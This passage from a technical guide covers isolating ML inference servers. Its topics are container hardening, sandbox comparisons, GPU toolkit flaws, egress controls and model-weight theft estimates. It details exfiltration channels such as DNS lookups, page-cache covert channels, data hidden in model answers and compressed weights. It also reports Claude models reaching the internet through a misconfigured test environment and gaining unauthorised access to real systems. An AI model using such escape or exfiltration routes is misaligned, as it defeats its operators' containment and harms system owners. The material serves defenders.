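| Vertex AI agents | Permission to update an agent | The project's chat sessions, agent memories and stored files | "Working as intended" |
| Ray on Vertex AI | A read-only role | Read and write access to the project's storage and BigQuery | "Working as intended" |
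| SageMaker | Code running under the default role | Read and write access to all S3 storage in the account | "Operating as expected", but narrowed the role |

Google patched Dialogflow but left the Vertex AI agents' default alone, possibly because a customer can give an agent a different account, whereas Dialogflow's chatbots all shared one environment. That does not explain the Ray case, where the only remedy Shparaga and Hasson could offer was to remove permissions from people who were supposed to have read-only access. Of the four cases, Ray's is the hardest to defend as intended behaviour.

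The label matters because a flaw usually gets a CVE number, which security scanners check for, and a patch that reaches everyone who updates. A default that works as intended gets neither, so each customer has to discover and fix the problem separately. AWS's emails were a sensible compromise because they identified the roles customers should check without describing the services as broken.

Nearly all of these findings come from companies that sell security products, including Palo Alto Networks, Aqua, XM Cyber (where Shparaga and Hasson work), Wiz, Lasso and Varonis. These companies have an interest in making cloud platforms sound dangerous, and some of their reports recommend the company's own software as a remedy. They also publish successful attacks without counting the failed ones. They mostly tested their own projects, so their results show what an attacker could do but provide little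 evidence of how often attackers do it.

The basic facts are still fairly solid. Google and AWS changed software, roles or documentation in response to most of the reports, and Google confirms in its own documentation that training jobs run by default under an account with access to storage and BigQuery. The worst outcomes the researchers describe call for more caution. Aqua's route from a single model to control of an AWS account, for example, works only if a privileged user later deploys a template that the attacker has altered. Denying inference servers write access to those templates closes that route, regardless of AWS's defaults.

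## Isolating the inference process

An operator can rarely be certain that a model is safe, so the inference server should have as little access to its host machine as possible. Default container settings grant a good deal of access that no inference server needs, and an administrator can usually remove it without changing the model.

### Hardening an ordinary container

Processes in a container run as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system, unless the image or the administrator names another user. An inference server only has to read its model and listen for requests, which an ordinary user can do. When the server runs as an ordinary user, hostile code cannot alter the software installed in the container, and if it escapes, it usually lacks root's powers on the host. Switching from root tends to break images that keep their caches in root's home folder. If a server must run as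 root, a user namespace can map root inside the container to an unprivileged account outside it.

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. Container software typically grants some of them, but an inference server normally needs none. Dropping them all stops hostile code from forging network packets or taking ownership of other users' files. It also breaks start-up scripts that begin as root and then switch to another user, so the image has to start as the right user. A separate setting prevents a process from gaining new privileges by launching a program that has them.

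The container's file system can be made read-only, except for a small temporary folder and perhaps a cache for GPU code that the server compiles while running. Hostile code then cannot modify the server's programs, though it can still run in memory or from the temporary folder. Libraries that download or compile something on first use will fail until the administrator finds out where they write and allows it. Preventing programs from running in the temporary folder is stricter, but it can stop libraries that compile code from working.

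A host mount makes a folder on the host machine visible inside the container. The digit classifier needs one mount, which should be read-only and hold the approved version of its model. Mounting the whole artifact store would let hostile code copy every other model. The most dangerous mount is the socket that controls the container software, because anyone who can use it can start a container with full access to the host. Removing mounts mostly inconveniences teams whose servers share a download cache, since each server then has to fetch its own files.

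Linux can filter a program's system calls, or requests to the kernel, with seccomp. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that Docker's current default filter always allows 361 calls. An ordinary Python program needs far fewer. In the paper's test, a container that repeatedly loaded two popular numerical libraries used 62 different calls. A tight filter keeps hostile code away from kernel features that the server never uses, some of which have a long history of flaws. But a server may need a call only when it handles an error or after a library update, and it can crash if the filter blocks that call. It is sensible to start with the default filter and tighten it only after recording the server's calls under realistic load.

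Limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes stop a hostile model from starving everything else on the machine. The right values depend on the model. A classifier uses nearly the same amount of memory for every request, whereas a language model needs more as conversations grow longer, and the kernel may kill the server if the memory limit is too low. The process limit also counts threads, and numerical libraries can start dozens of them. None of these limits covers GPU memory.

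Administrators should also check which settings are in force, because the software that launches the container may override them. Daytona, a product for running AI-written code, starts its containers in privileged mode. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this disabled the system-call filter and three other protections, which customers could not restore without editing Daytona's source code. Customers also could not set a process limit, because the product had no field for one.

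For the digit classifier, a complete minimal configuration would be:

- The server runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities and no way to gain privileges. Privileged mode is off.
- The file system is read-only, apart from a 64 MB temporary folder that disappears when the container stops.
- One host folder is visible, read-only, with the approved version of the classifier and nothing else.
- The default system-call filter is on, and the container has its own network settings, process list and shared memory instead of the host's.
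- The container can use one processor core, 1 GB of memory and 100 processes and threads.
- The container has no GPU, because such a small model runs well without one.
- It has no credentials and cannot open connections to other machines, which takes controls outside the container as well.

The numbers are starting points to adjust after testing. With these settings, a malicious classifier could still read the pictures that customers send and return wrong digits. To do much more, it would have to exploit a flaw in the kernel or the container software.

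### Why the shared kernel remains a risk

All containers on a machine share its kernel, so hostile code in one container that exploits a flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted system call can read the memory, files and tokens of every other container. In the blast-radius graph, the flaw adds an edge from that container to its host, and the host already has edges to everything running on it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel flaws between May 2024 and May 2026. Most would be useless to a hostile model because they concern hardware the machine lacks, involve features a container cannot reach, or only cause a crash. But an attacker needs only one that works, and administrators often delay kernel updates because they usually require a restart.

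The software that sets up containers can also have flaws that could let code escape. Runc, which does this setup for Docker and most other container systems, had four such flaws in the same two years. Three were disclosed on one day in November 2025, and they resembled at least three older ones. The researchers attribute the pattern to runc's design, which requires it to arrange files and mounts on a kernel it shares with the code it is confining.

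### Three stronger boundaries

A strict system-call filter, a user-space kernel and a microVM each add isolation between a malicious model and the host's kernel. They differ, for example, in what happens when the inference process opens the classifier's weights file.

A system-call filter makes the host kernel check each call from the inference process against a list. If the list allows the call, such as a request to open a file, the host kernel carries it out itself. The filter adds almost no delay and needs no new software, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in the kernel code that handles an allowed call.

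gVisor, which Google developed, puts a user-space kernel between the container and the host. This is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, that reimplements much of Linux. gVisor redirects the server's call to the Sentry, which gets the file through a helper process and returns the contents. The Sentry makes some calls to the host kernel to do its own work, but a filter restricts it to 84 of them. An attacker therefore usually has to take over the Sentry first and then find a second flaw that those 84 calls can reach. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in Linux that a program inside gVisor cannot exploit because the Sentry handles the relevant calls.

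A microVM gives the container its own kernel, running on virtual hardware. When the inference server reads a file, its system call goes to this guest kernel, which requests the data from a virtual disk. A program on the host called the virtual machine monitor supplies the data. Hostile code that takes over the guest kernel still has to break out through the monitor or the processor's virtualisation features. Firecracker, developed at Amazon, is a deliberately small monitor with a filter that restricts it to 55 different system calls. Kata Containers lets Kubernetes start containers inside virtual machines and can use Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or the older and larger QEMU as the monitor.

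gVisor and microVMs cause different practical problems. gVisor lacks some Linux features, so a program that depends on io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing files, gets an error. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel and has fewer problems of this kind, but each one takes extra memory. It also needs hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud machines do not offer because they are virtual machines already.

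### A comparison of five sandboxes

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five sandbox products with their default settings on one type of server. They tried 14 kernel features and device or file accesses that past attacks had used, and ran 28 checks for information about the host. They also counted published flaws that could allow an escape, and looked up how current each product's isolation software was.

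| Product | Isolation | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Escape flaws in two years | Isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 11 | 10 | 4 | Current |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 0 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
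| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | None published | Updated every 1–3 months |

The count of risky features overstates the risk of microVMs. Daytona and Microsandbox both score 11, but Daytona's features belong to the host's kernel, while Microsandbox's mostly belong to the guest's. An attacker who exploits a feature of the guest's kernel must still escape the virtual machine. Arrakis has a real weakness, because code inside its sandbox can reach the interface for starting more virtual machines, which an inference server never needs.

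The leaked details are less serious than an escape but still useful to an attacker. Daytona's containers could read the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let hostile code in two containers discover that both were running on the same machine.

Both of Firecracker's escape flaws appeared in 2026. One allowed an out-of-bounds memory write in a virtual device, and the other could overwrite files on the host. Neither came with a public demonstration of a full takeover. Firecracker's tight filter did not prevent the flaws because it restricts which system calls the monitor can make but does not correct bugs in the monitor's own code.

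These flaw counts are too small to show which design is safest. Libkrun has no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign that anyone had looked hard for them. The evidence for gVisor is better because its developers continuously run automated tests that send it unusual calls, and they publish the results. The researchers declined to rank the products overall, but gVisor was the only one that met, without reservations, their standard for resisting escapes.

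A strong design also gives limited protection if the operator runs an old version. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including a fix for a flaw that could let code escape. E2B's self-hosted default had lacked a fix for one of the Firecracker flaws for at least 44 days. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five but all the recent runc fixes. An outdated version is the easiest problem in the table for an operator to correct. The operator can check which version of the isolation software a product installs and update that software separately if the vendor falls behind.

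The study assumes a single organisation running untrusted code on its own machines. It excludes attacks between customers and attacks that infer secrets from timing. The researchers did not test speed or GPUs.

### Leaks through shared storage

Two sandboxes can leak information to each other even if no process escapes from either one. Linux keeps recently read parts of files in spare memory, called the page cache, so that the next read is faster. If two sandboxes read the same file on the host, a process in either one can use the speed of its own read to detect whether the other sandbox has used that part of the file recently.

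In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), Abudraham, Chen and colleagues tested whether stronger isolation removes this signal. One sandbox read part of a file, and a second sandbox timed its own read of the same part. The timing difference appeared between Docker containers, between gVisor sandboxes and between Kata virtual machines that shared a folder on the host.

The storage mattered most. When Kata used virtual disks stored in ordinary host files, a first read took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as one that followed another sandbox's read. The difference essentially vanished when reads bypassed the host's page cache or the virtual disks were on a dedicated physical drive.

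They then tried to spy on a website running WordPress with a MySQL database. From the attacking sandbox, they timed reads of the database program's file to infer which of six actions had just taken place, such as publishing a post or logging out. They were right 97.7% of the time with one gVisor configuration and 49.7% with another, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

This does not apply directly to inference. A typical server reads its weights once, when it starts, and then works from memory. An attacker would probably learn which model another customer had just loaded, but little or nothing about that customer's requests. Software that reads parts of the weights from disk as it needs them might reveal more, but Abudraham and colleagues did not test any inference server.

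Two cooperating programs can also use the same effect to communicate. In gVisor's slower configuration, they exchanged 291 bits a second with an error rate of about 2%. If an attacker controls two sandboxes on a machine and only one has network access, the one without access could pass a 64-character password to the other in about two seconds. Passing a 1 GB model would take more than 300 days, so the channel is a much greater risk to short secrets than to model weights.

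Giving each sandbox its own storage, or bypassing the host's cache, closes the channel, but eight servers that load the same model can then no longer share one cached copy, and restarts become slower. A platform that puts different customers on one machine has good reason to accept these drawbacks, while a company whose machines run only its own models can usually leave the cache shared.

### What the isolation costs

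Published overheads often come from workloads unlike GPU inference. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes security for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor reportedly adds 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an agent opens a network connection, and about 20% to 40% to the time taken to read a file from start to finish. The agents sent requests to Anthropic's Claude through AWS rather than running a model themselves. They waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer, so the connection delay added at most 1%.

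The figures are rough even for those agents. Maiti does not explain how the measurements were made, and lists gVisor as part of the system the company was moving to, while the agents were still running on ordinary virtual machines.

On a server that runs its own model, the slower reads matter mainly at start-up. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the disk reads 1 GB a second, loading takes 14 seconds, or 17 to 20 with the slowdown implied by Maiti's figures. The extra delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but customers would notice it on a platform that started a server only when a request arrived.

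The connection delay could matter more for very fast models. If the digit classifier answered in one millisecond and every client opened a new connection, each answer would take three to six milliseconds. Clients that keep their connections open face the delay only once.

gVisor's developers say that it adds negligible overhead to the GPU work itself, though they give no measurements. The claim is plausible, because gVisor copies each request for the GPU and passes it on, and the GPU then runs at its normal speed. The share of time lost should rise when a model sends the GPU many very short tasks. An operator can measure the overhead by running the same model with and without gVisor under a normal day's traffic and comparing the slowest requests as well as the average.

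### Why GPUs weaken isolation

To use a GPU, an inference server has to communicate with the GPU's driver, which is large and runs inside the host's kernel. A flaw in the driver can give hostile code control of the host, even if the container is otherwise well hardened. An ordinary system-call filter helps little because programs send most of their requests to the driver through one general-purpose call, so a filter that lets the GPU work also allows nearly all of those requests.

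gVisor can be more selective. It allows only the driver requests that its developers have added support for, chosen by running many real GPU programs, and it blocks the rest. By default it also leaves out the driver's graphics and video functions, which most inference servers don't need. But the host's driver still carries out every permitted request. gVisor's developers say that it is much less effective against flaws in NVIDIA's driver than against flaws elsewhere in Linux, and they urge users to install driver updates promptly.

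That advice may be hard to follow, because each gVisor release works only with particular driver versions. If NVIDIA publishes an urgent fix in a version that gVisor does not yet support, the operator may have to choose between running an old driver and turning gVisor off.

#### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Containers usually get access to a GPU through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with high privileges while the container is being set up. Several flaws in the toolkit have allowed attackers to escape the container.

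| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Reach the host's files from a specially made container image | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same, despite an earlier fix | Up to 1.17.3 | Any later version |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Run code with elevated permissions | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Run code, gain privileges and alter data | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

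According to AVID, a database of AI flaws, CVE-2024-0132 affected the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's default configuration. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, the Wiz researchers who presented the flaw, worked with NVIDIA on the fix. However, Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Container Toolkit · CVE-2025-23359* describes a way around an earlier patch.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the July 2025 flaw at 9.0 out of 10, and Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* identifies the release that fixed it. The newest of the four flaws became public on 1 July 2026, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* scores it at 8.5. Red Hat offers no workaround, so administrators have to update. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) also lists NVIDIA's GPU Operator as affected, up to version 26.3.1. Many companies use the GPU Operator to install the toolkit on Kubernetes,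 and they need to update the Operator too.

To exploit CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an attacker had to supply the container image. Any customer of a platform that runs customers' images could have tried this, but a malicious model could not have been used this way against a company that builds its own images and takes only weights from outside. Platforms that use gVisor still need to update the toolkit, because gVisor can rely on it to set up GPU access.

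#### GPUs in virtual machines

A microVM can protect the host from driver flaws if the host assigns it a whole GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The driver then runs in the microVM's kernel, so an attacker who exploits the driver takes over the microVM instead of the host. GPUs can read and write memory without going through the processor, so the host also needs an IOMMU, a hardware component that confines the GPU to the microVM's memory.

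Kata supports this. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* recommends the combination for untrusted workloads and adds that the virtual machine can use only the devices assigned to it. Kata Containers tests a complete QEMU-based GPU setup as part of its development process. For confidential computing, in which the hardware also protects a virtual machine from the host's operator, Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* lists support for pods with one physical GPU, or with several on NVIDIA systems that link GPUs together.

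Firecracker was further behind on GPU support in mid-2026. NewReleases' *firecracker-microvm/firecracker v1.16.0* covers the June release, which let users attach storage and network devices to a running microVM. A proposal by the developer ShadowCurse (2026) to add passthrough for GPUs and other devices was still open that month. The proposed passthrough requires an IOMMU, and a microVM that uses it cannot be snapshotted. Platforms use snapshots to start microVMs quickly, so GPU servers on Firecracker would lose one of its main advantages.

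For now, Kata with QEMU is the better choice for an operator who wants a GPU inside a virtual machine. QEMU has more code than Firecracker that could contain flaws, but this setup is still worthwhile for untrusted models because it keeps NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel.

The greater obstacle is cost. Giving each of the company's 40 models a virtual machine with its own GPU would require 40 GPUs, many of which would be idle most of the time. Containers can share a GPU, with or without gVisor, but they depend on NVIDIA's driver and hardware to keep their data apart. gVisor adds no hardware isolation, and it does not support the device files that NVIDIA mainly uses to divide one GPU into separate instances. For small models like the digit classifier, the cheapest option is to use no GPU.

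### Is a container a security boundary?

Security engineers often say that a container is not a security boundary. Ben-Sasson and Riancho make the narrower claim that containers "should not be a sole security barrier". The argument is that code in a container uses the host's kernel directly, and people keep finding flaws in the kernel and the software around it, so an attacker who can run code for long enough will eventually have one that works. The argument is stronger for GPU servers because of the toolkit's record, and researchers have used such a flaw to escape from their own containers on some shared platforms.

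Containers have had escape flaws, but so has Firecracker, and virtual machines are still considered a security boundary. A hardened container blocks any attacker who lacks a working exploit for its particular kernel and configuration. It would probably stop most of the malicious models that researchers have found on public platforms, since they mostly do simple things like opening a connection to the attacker or collecting information about the machine. How much an operator can rely on the container depends on who supplies the model and who else uses the machine.

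Ali and Case's scan found about one malicious upload in 2,600 on Hugging Face. At that rate, a platform that runs 100,000 models from strangers should expect to run about 38 malicious ones. The platform also attracts attackers who want to reach its other customers, so somebody will eventually try to escape the sandbox. It should use virtual machines with their own GPUs and separate storage. If it can't afford that, gVisor is the next best choice, preferably with only one customer's models on each machine.

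A company that trains its own models and runs them on dedicated machines is at the other extreme. Its main risks are a compromised training job or a bug in the inference server, and an attacker who escapes from one container reaches only the models on the same machine. If the company with 40 models puts eight on each machine, grouping them by team limits an escape to one team's models, at no extra cost, whereas mixing them can expose models from all five teams. A hardened container is a reasonable main defence here, and the company would probably gain more from installing updates promptly than from moving everything into microVMs.

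Many companies mostly run their own models but sometimes try an unfamiliar publisher's model that needs custom code. They can run their own models in hardened containers and the unfamiliar one in gVisor or Kata, or on a separate rented machine that holds nothing valuable. The rented machine is often the easiest to arrange, since the cloud provider's virtual machine then isolates the model.

A weakness of this reply is that the answers to both questions can change without anyone noticing. Kubernetes normally places a new container on whichever machine has room, so a downloaded model can end up beside the fraud detector unless an administrator has set rules against it. A team may also start with its own weights and later add somebody else's adapter or custom code. A company that relies on containers because it trusts its models needs to enforce that assumption, for example by having the deployment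 system keep models without a reviewer's signature off machines that use ordinary containers. If it cannot, it should choose the stronger boundary from the start.

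## Cutting off network access and credentials

A malicious digit classifier can do harm from inside a hardened container without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the container software. If it can connect to the internet, it can send customers' pictures to an attacker and receive instructions. If it can reach the company's internal network, it can look for services that require no login, such as an MLflow server with default settings. If it finds a credential, it can do whatever the credential's account is allowed to do.

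### Denying outbound connections by default

An inference server answers connections that its clients open and rarely needs to open any itself. An administrator can therefore set a firewall to block every connection that starts inside the sandbox while still allowing replies to clients. The firewall has to run outside the sandbox so that hostile code inside it can't change the firewall's rules.

A Kubernetes pod can contact any other pod, and usually the internet, until an administrator applies a network policy that restricts it. A policy that covers only incoming traffic leaves outgoing traffic open. Kubernetes also accepts policies that the cluster's networking software does not enforce, so a correct policy can have no effect.

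The only way to be sure that network access is blocked is to try the forbidden connections. NIST's control on exfiltration, the removal of data without permission, requires organisations to both prevent it and test for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable models, includes this control. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes automatic tests that check that two machines can't exchange traffic when they shouldn't be able to. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that its sandboxes may sometimes have configuration errors that a capable model could use to escape. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained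 unauthorised access to real systems.

Blocking outbound traffic also breaks some harmless software. Model libraries may check for newer files or send usage statistics when they start, and a blocked connection often causes a long delay instead of a clear error. Most of these features can be turned off. Monitoring can continue if the monitoring system connects to the server to collect measurements.

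### Taking credentials away from the server

The metadata service has a local address that a rule blocking internet access may not cover, so it needs its own rule and test. Cloud providers can require a special form of request, which stops many forged requests of the kind that MLflow's webhooks allowed. But code running in the container can send requests in that form. On Google Cloud, the same address also handles name lookups, so blocking it completely can break them. Administrators should therefore also give the machine's own account as few permissions as possible, so that hostile code gains little if the block fails.

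The token that Kubernetes places in each pod identifies the pod to the cluster's control interface. With default permissions, the token is not very useful to an attacker. But if somebody adds permissions to the default account for one program, every other pod that uses the account gets them too. The digit classifier never contacts the control interface, so its pod should have no token. Some cloud providers' tools add a second token for cloud services, which the administrator has to remove separately.

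Something still has to fetch the model. KServe's loader does this in the same pod as the inference server, so the two share an account. A safer arrangement puts them in separate pods:

1. The deployment system starts a fetcher and tells it which model to get, for example version 7 of the digit classifier.
2. The fetcher proves its identity to a credential service and receives a credential that can read only that version, for a few minutes.
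3. The fetcher downloads the file, compares its fingerprint with the approved one and writes it to a storage volume. It never loads the model, so code in the file does not run.
4. The fetcher stops, and the inference server starts with the volume attached read-only. The server has no credentials and cannot open outbound connections.

This takes more work to set up and requires storage that both pods can use. If the model needs a customer record to answer a request, the application sending the request can look up the record and include it, so the inference server does not need a database credential either.

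The credential has to last long enough for the model to download. A 140 GB language model takes about two minutes to download at 10 Gbit/s but nearly 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, so a five-minute credential may expire before a slow download finishes. Storage systems often check a link only when a request starts, so a download made in a single request can often continue after the link expires.

A short credential lifetime mainly protects against someone who finds the credential later, for example in a log. It does much less against hostile code that is already running. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its privileged cloud identities must reauthenticate every hour. At 10 Gbit/s, an hour is long enough to copy 4.5 terabytes, so limiting which files a credential can read matters more than limiting its lifetime. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved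 network locations, even if the credential is valid. Like Google's agent identities, this check does not stop hostile code that is already inside.

### What an allowlist lets through

Some programs need outbound connections, such as coding agents that have to read documentation and install packages. Administrators usually restrict them to an allowlist of destinations. Anthropic's February report mentions internal agents that run in sandboxes with access to approved websites and some internal tools.

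An allowlist controls only where the sandbox can send data directly. Suppose the blast-radius graph also has "can send data to" edges. Data can get out of the company if any path of these edges leads from the sandbox to an outside machine, even if the company owns every destination on the allowlist.

Name lookups are the easiest path out of a sandbox to overlook. Before contacting a server by name, a program asks a resolver for the server's address. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, eventually to a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive whatever the sandbox put in the name. A name can have about 250 characters, enough for one lookup to carry a password. A server that makes no outbound connections needs no lookups. If a program needs a few internal names, it can use a resolver that answers only for those and forwards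 nothing.

A package mirror that fetches missing packages on demand passes the requested name to the public index, so hostile code can send data out by encoding it in the name. If the mirror also accepts uploads, the code can leave data there for another program to collect, or replace a package that other teams install. A mirror that holds a fixed set of approved packages and refuses uploads avoids both problems, but someone has to add each new package.

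Shared proxies often filter traffic by host name. That works badly for cloud storage, where thousands of customers may use the same host name. If the allowlist includes that name so that a sandbox can reach the company's bucket, hostile code can also send files to an attacker's bucket. The proxy can distinguish between buckets only if it decrypts the traffic, but it then handles everyone's data unencrypted, which makes it a more valuable target. Some cloud providers let a company restrict a private connection to its own buckets, which is usually the simpler fix.

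Any service that a sandbox can reach is part of the sandbox's boundary. If untrusted models use a package mirror, an administrator should patch and restrict it as carefully as the sandbox software. Allowlists should therefore be short, and an ordinary inference server's allowlist should be empty.

A model can leak secrets through its answers even when the network allowlist is empty. KServe's digit classifier returns ten scores along with the digit. If each score is a 32-bit number, the scores have room for 320 bits, so a hostile model could hide a 256-bit key in a single answer to an attacker who is also a customer. An answer that contains only the digit carries about 3.3 bits, so leaking the same key would take 78 answers. Returning less detail slows the leak but does not stop it, so the server should not hold the key.

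### How long it takes to steal a model

A company can also limit how much data leaves a data centre, whatever the destination. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. Model weights are often much larger than anything else a server sends, so a low limit can delay their theft without affecting customers.

The time in seconds to move a file of S bytes at R bits per second is:

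T = 8S / R

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. At 10 Mbit/s, moving it takes 8 × 140 × 10⁹ / 10⁷ = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours. The table compares this with other things an attacker might want.

| What the attacker takes | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Time at 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 31 hours | 130 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 10 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
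| Adapter | 200 MB | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10,000 customer records of 1 kB each | 10 MB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 64-character key | 64 bytes | Under a millisecond | 5 milliseconds |

The second row comes from an experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A company that compresses a model normally wants it to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can spend time repairing it. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens (short pieces of text). Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

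Results were less alarming for a larger model with seven billion parameters, which fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would cut the theft to 19 hours at the lower rate. They based this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on full tests of the model's performance. Defenders should assume that a thief will compress the weights, but nobody has shown that a model compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter would still be useful.

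#### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A careful thief may not send one large file. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the inference server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers. The number of days needed is:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each customer receives a day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed daily chance p of noticing the theft, the thief finishes with probability (1 − p)^T.

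For a text service running a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the researchers estimate M = 2.88 × 10¹³, E = 240,000, N = 200,000 and s = 0.1. At these values, a thief gets 4.8 billion bits a day and would need 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed model. Compressing the model by a factor of 32 reduces this to 188 days and, with p = 0.1%, raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%.

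These figures depend heavily on guesses. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of success falls from 83% to 15%. The formula also treats the daily chance as fixed, although 200,000 fake customers would probably be easier to notice than 200. Compression by a factor of 32 also noticeably degrades the model. At a slightly milder level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost eight points on MMLU.

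If each customer also receives one image a day, the theft with compression takes under four days instead of 188. By the same estimates, a limit of 100 kbit/s allows 8.64 billion bits a day, enough for 36,000 text customers but only about 700 who also receive a daily image. These are averages, so a real limit would need room for busy hours.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing outgoing text. Text usually compresses better than weights, so the company can then set a tighter limit on outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines limits with checks that the answers came from the model, leaving less room to hide data in them. It also recommends allowing outgoing messages only in response to incoming requests.

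#### What the limits protect

Egress limits protect large weights by giving the defender time to notice a theft. A 130-day delay is useful only if somebody is looking for the theft. The limit must also cover every way out, because a limit on the inference server doesn't slow an attacker who can download the model from the artifact store.

Bandwidth limits give almost no protection to small models, adapters, customer records or keys. At 100 kbit/s, someone could copy out the digit classifier's weights in a few minutes. Thiergart and colleagues state in their standard that a bandwidth limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that otherwise the organisation needs different controls. Research ideas are even harder to protect this way. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal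 some of them.

A stolen key may also let an attacker use a model without obtaining its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reviews the company's report, describes such a case. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, and the contractors had access to that model for about two weeks. They did not access any weights, so a bandwidth limit would not have helped.

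### How developers protect their own weights

AI developers apply many of these controls to their own models. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published a report that compares such protections using five security levels, based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report includes 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author of the report.

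The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, sets out what level 5 might require. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer keeps its most capable models in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware restricts how much data can leave each enclave, so the limit holds even if an attacker takes over the software. Larger amounts of data have to be moved on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

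The standard is a plan for 2028 or 2029 and does not describe any developer's current system. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Another approach is meant to make stolen copies unusable. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to particular machines. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it does not show that the protection works in practice.

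#### Anthropic's statements, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. It expected the bandwidth limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to take the model's weights before someone noticed.

The February 2026 report lists ten main controls, including bandwidth limits, hourly authentication, location checks, approval by a second employee for access to weights, and rules against writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. According to the report, the programme is not designed to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, a few similarly capable groups, or sophisticated insiders. The programme therefore falls well short of RAND's level 5.

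By August the list had hardly changed. According to the blog post on that month's report, Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet protect its weights against state attackers who use new attack methods. The company also removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes more recent work. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity would be lost, and had done less on physical security. It planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a particular set of weights, and had started signing all its internal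 token traffic, which had already revealed one rare, harmless error.

Anthropic has disclosed the names of its controls, some details of how they work, and the attackers it does not expect to stop. These disclosures don't substantiate its claim to be highly protected against most other attackers. The lists of controls omit the bandwidth limit, so an outsider can't use the formula above to estimate how long a theft would take. They also omit results from exfiltration tests.

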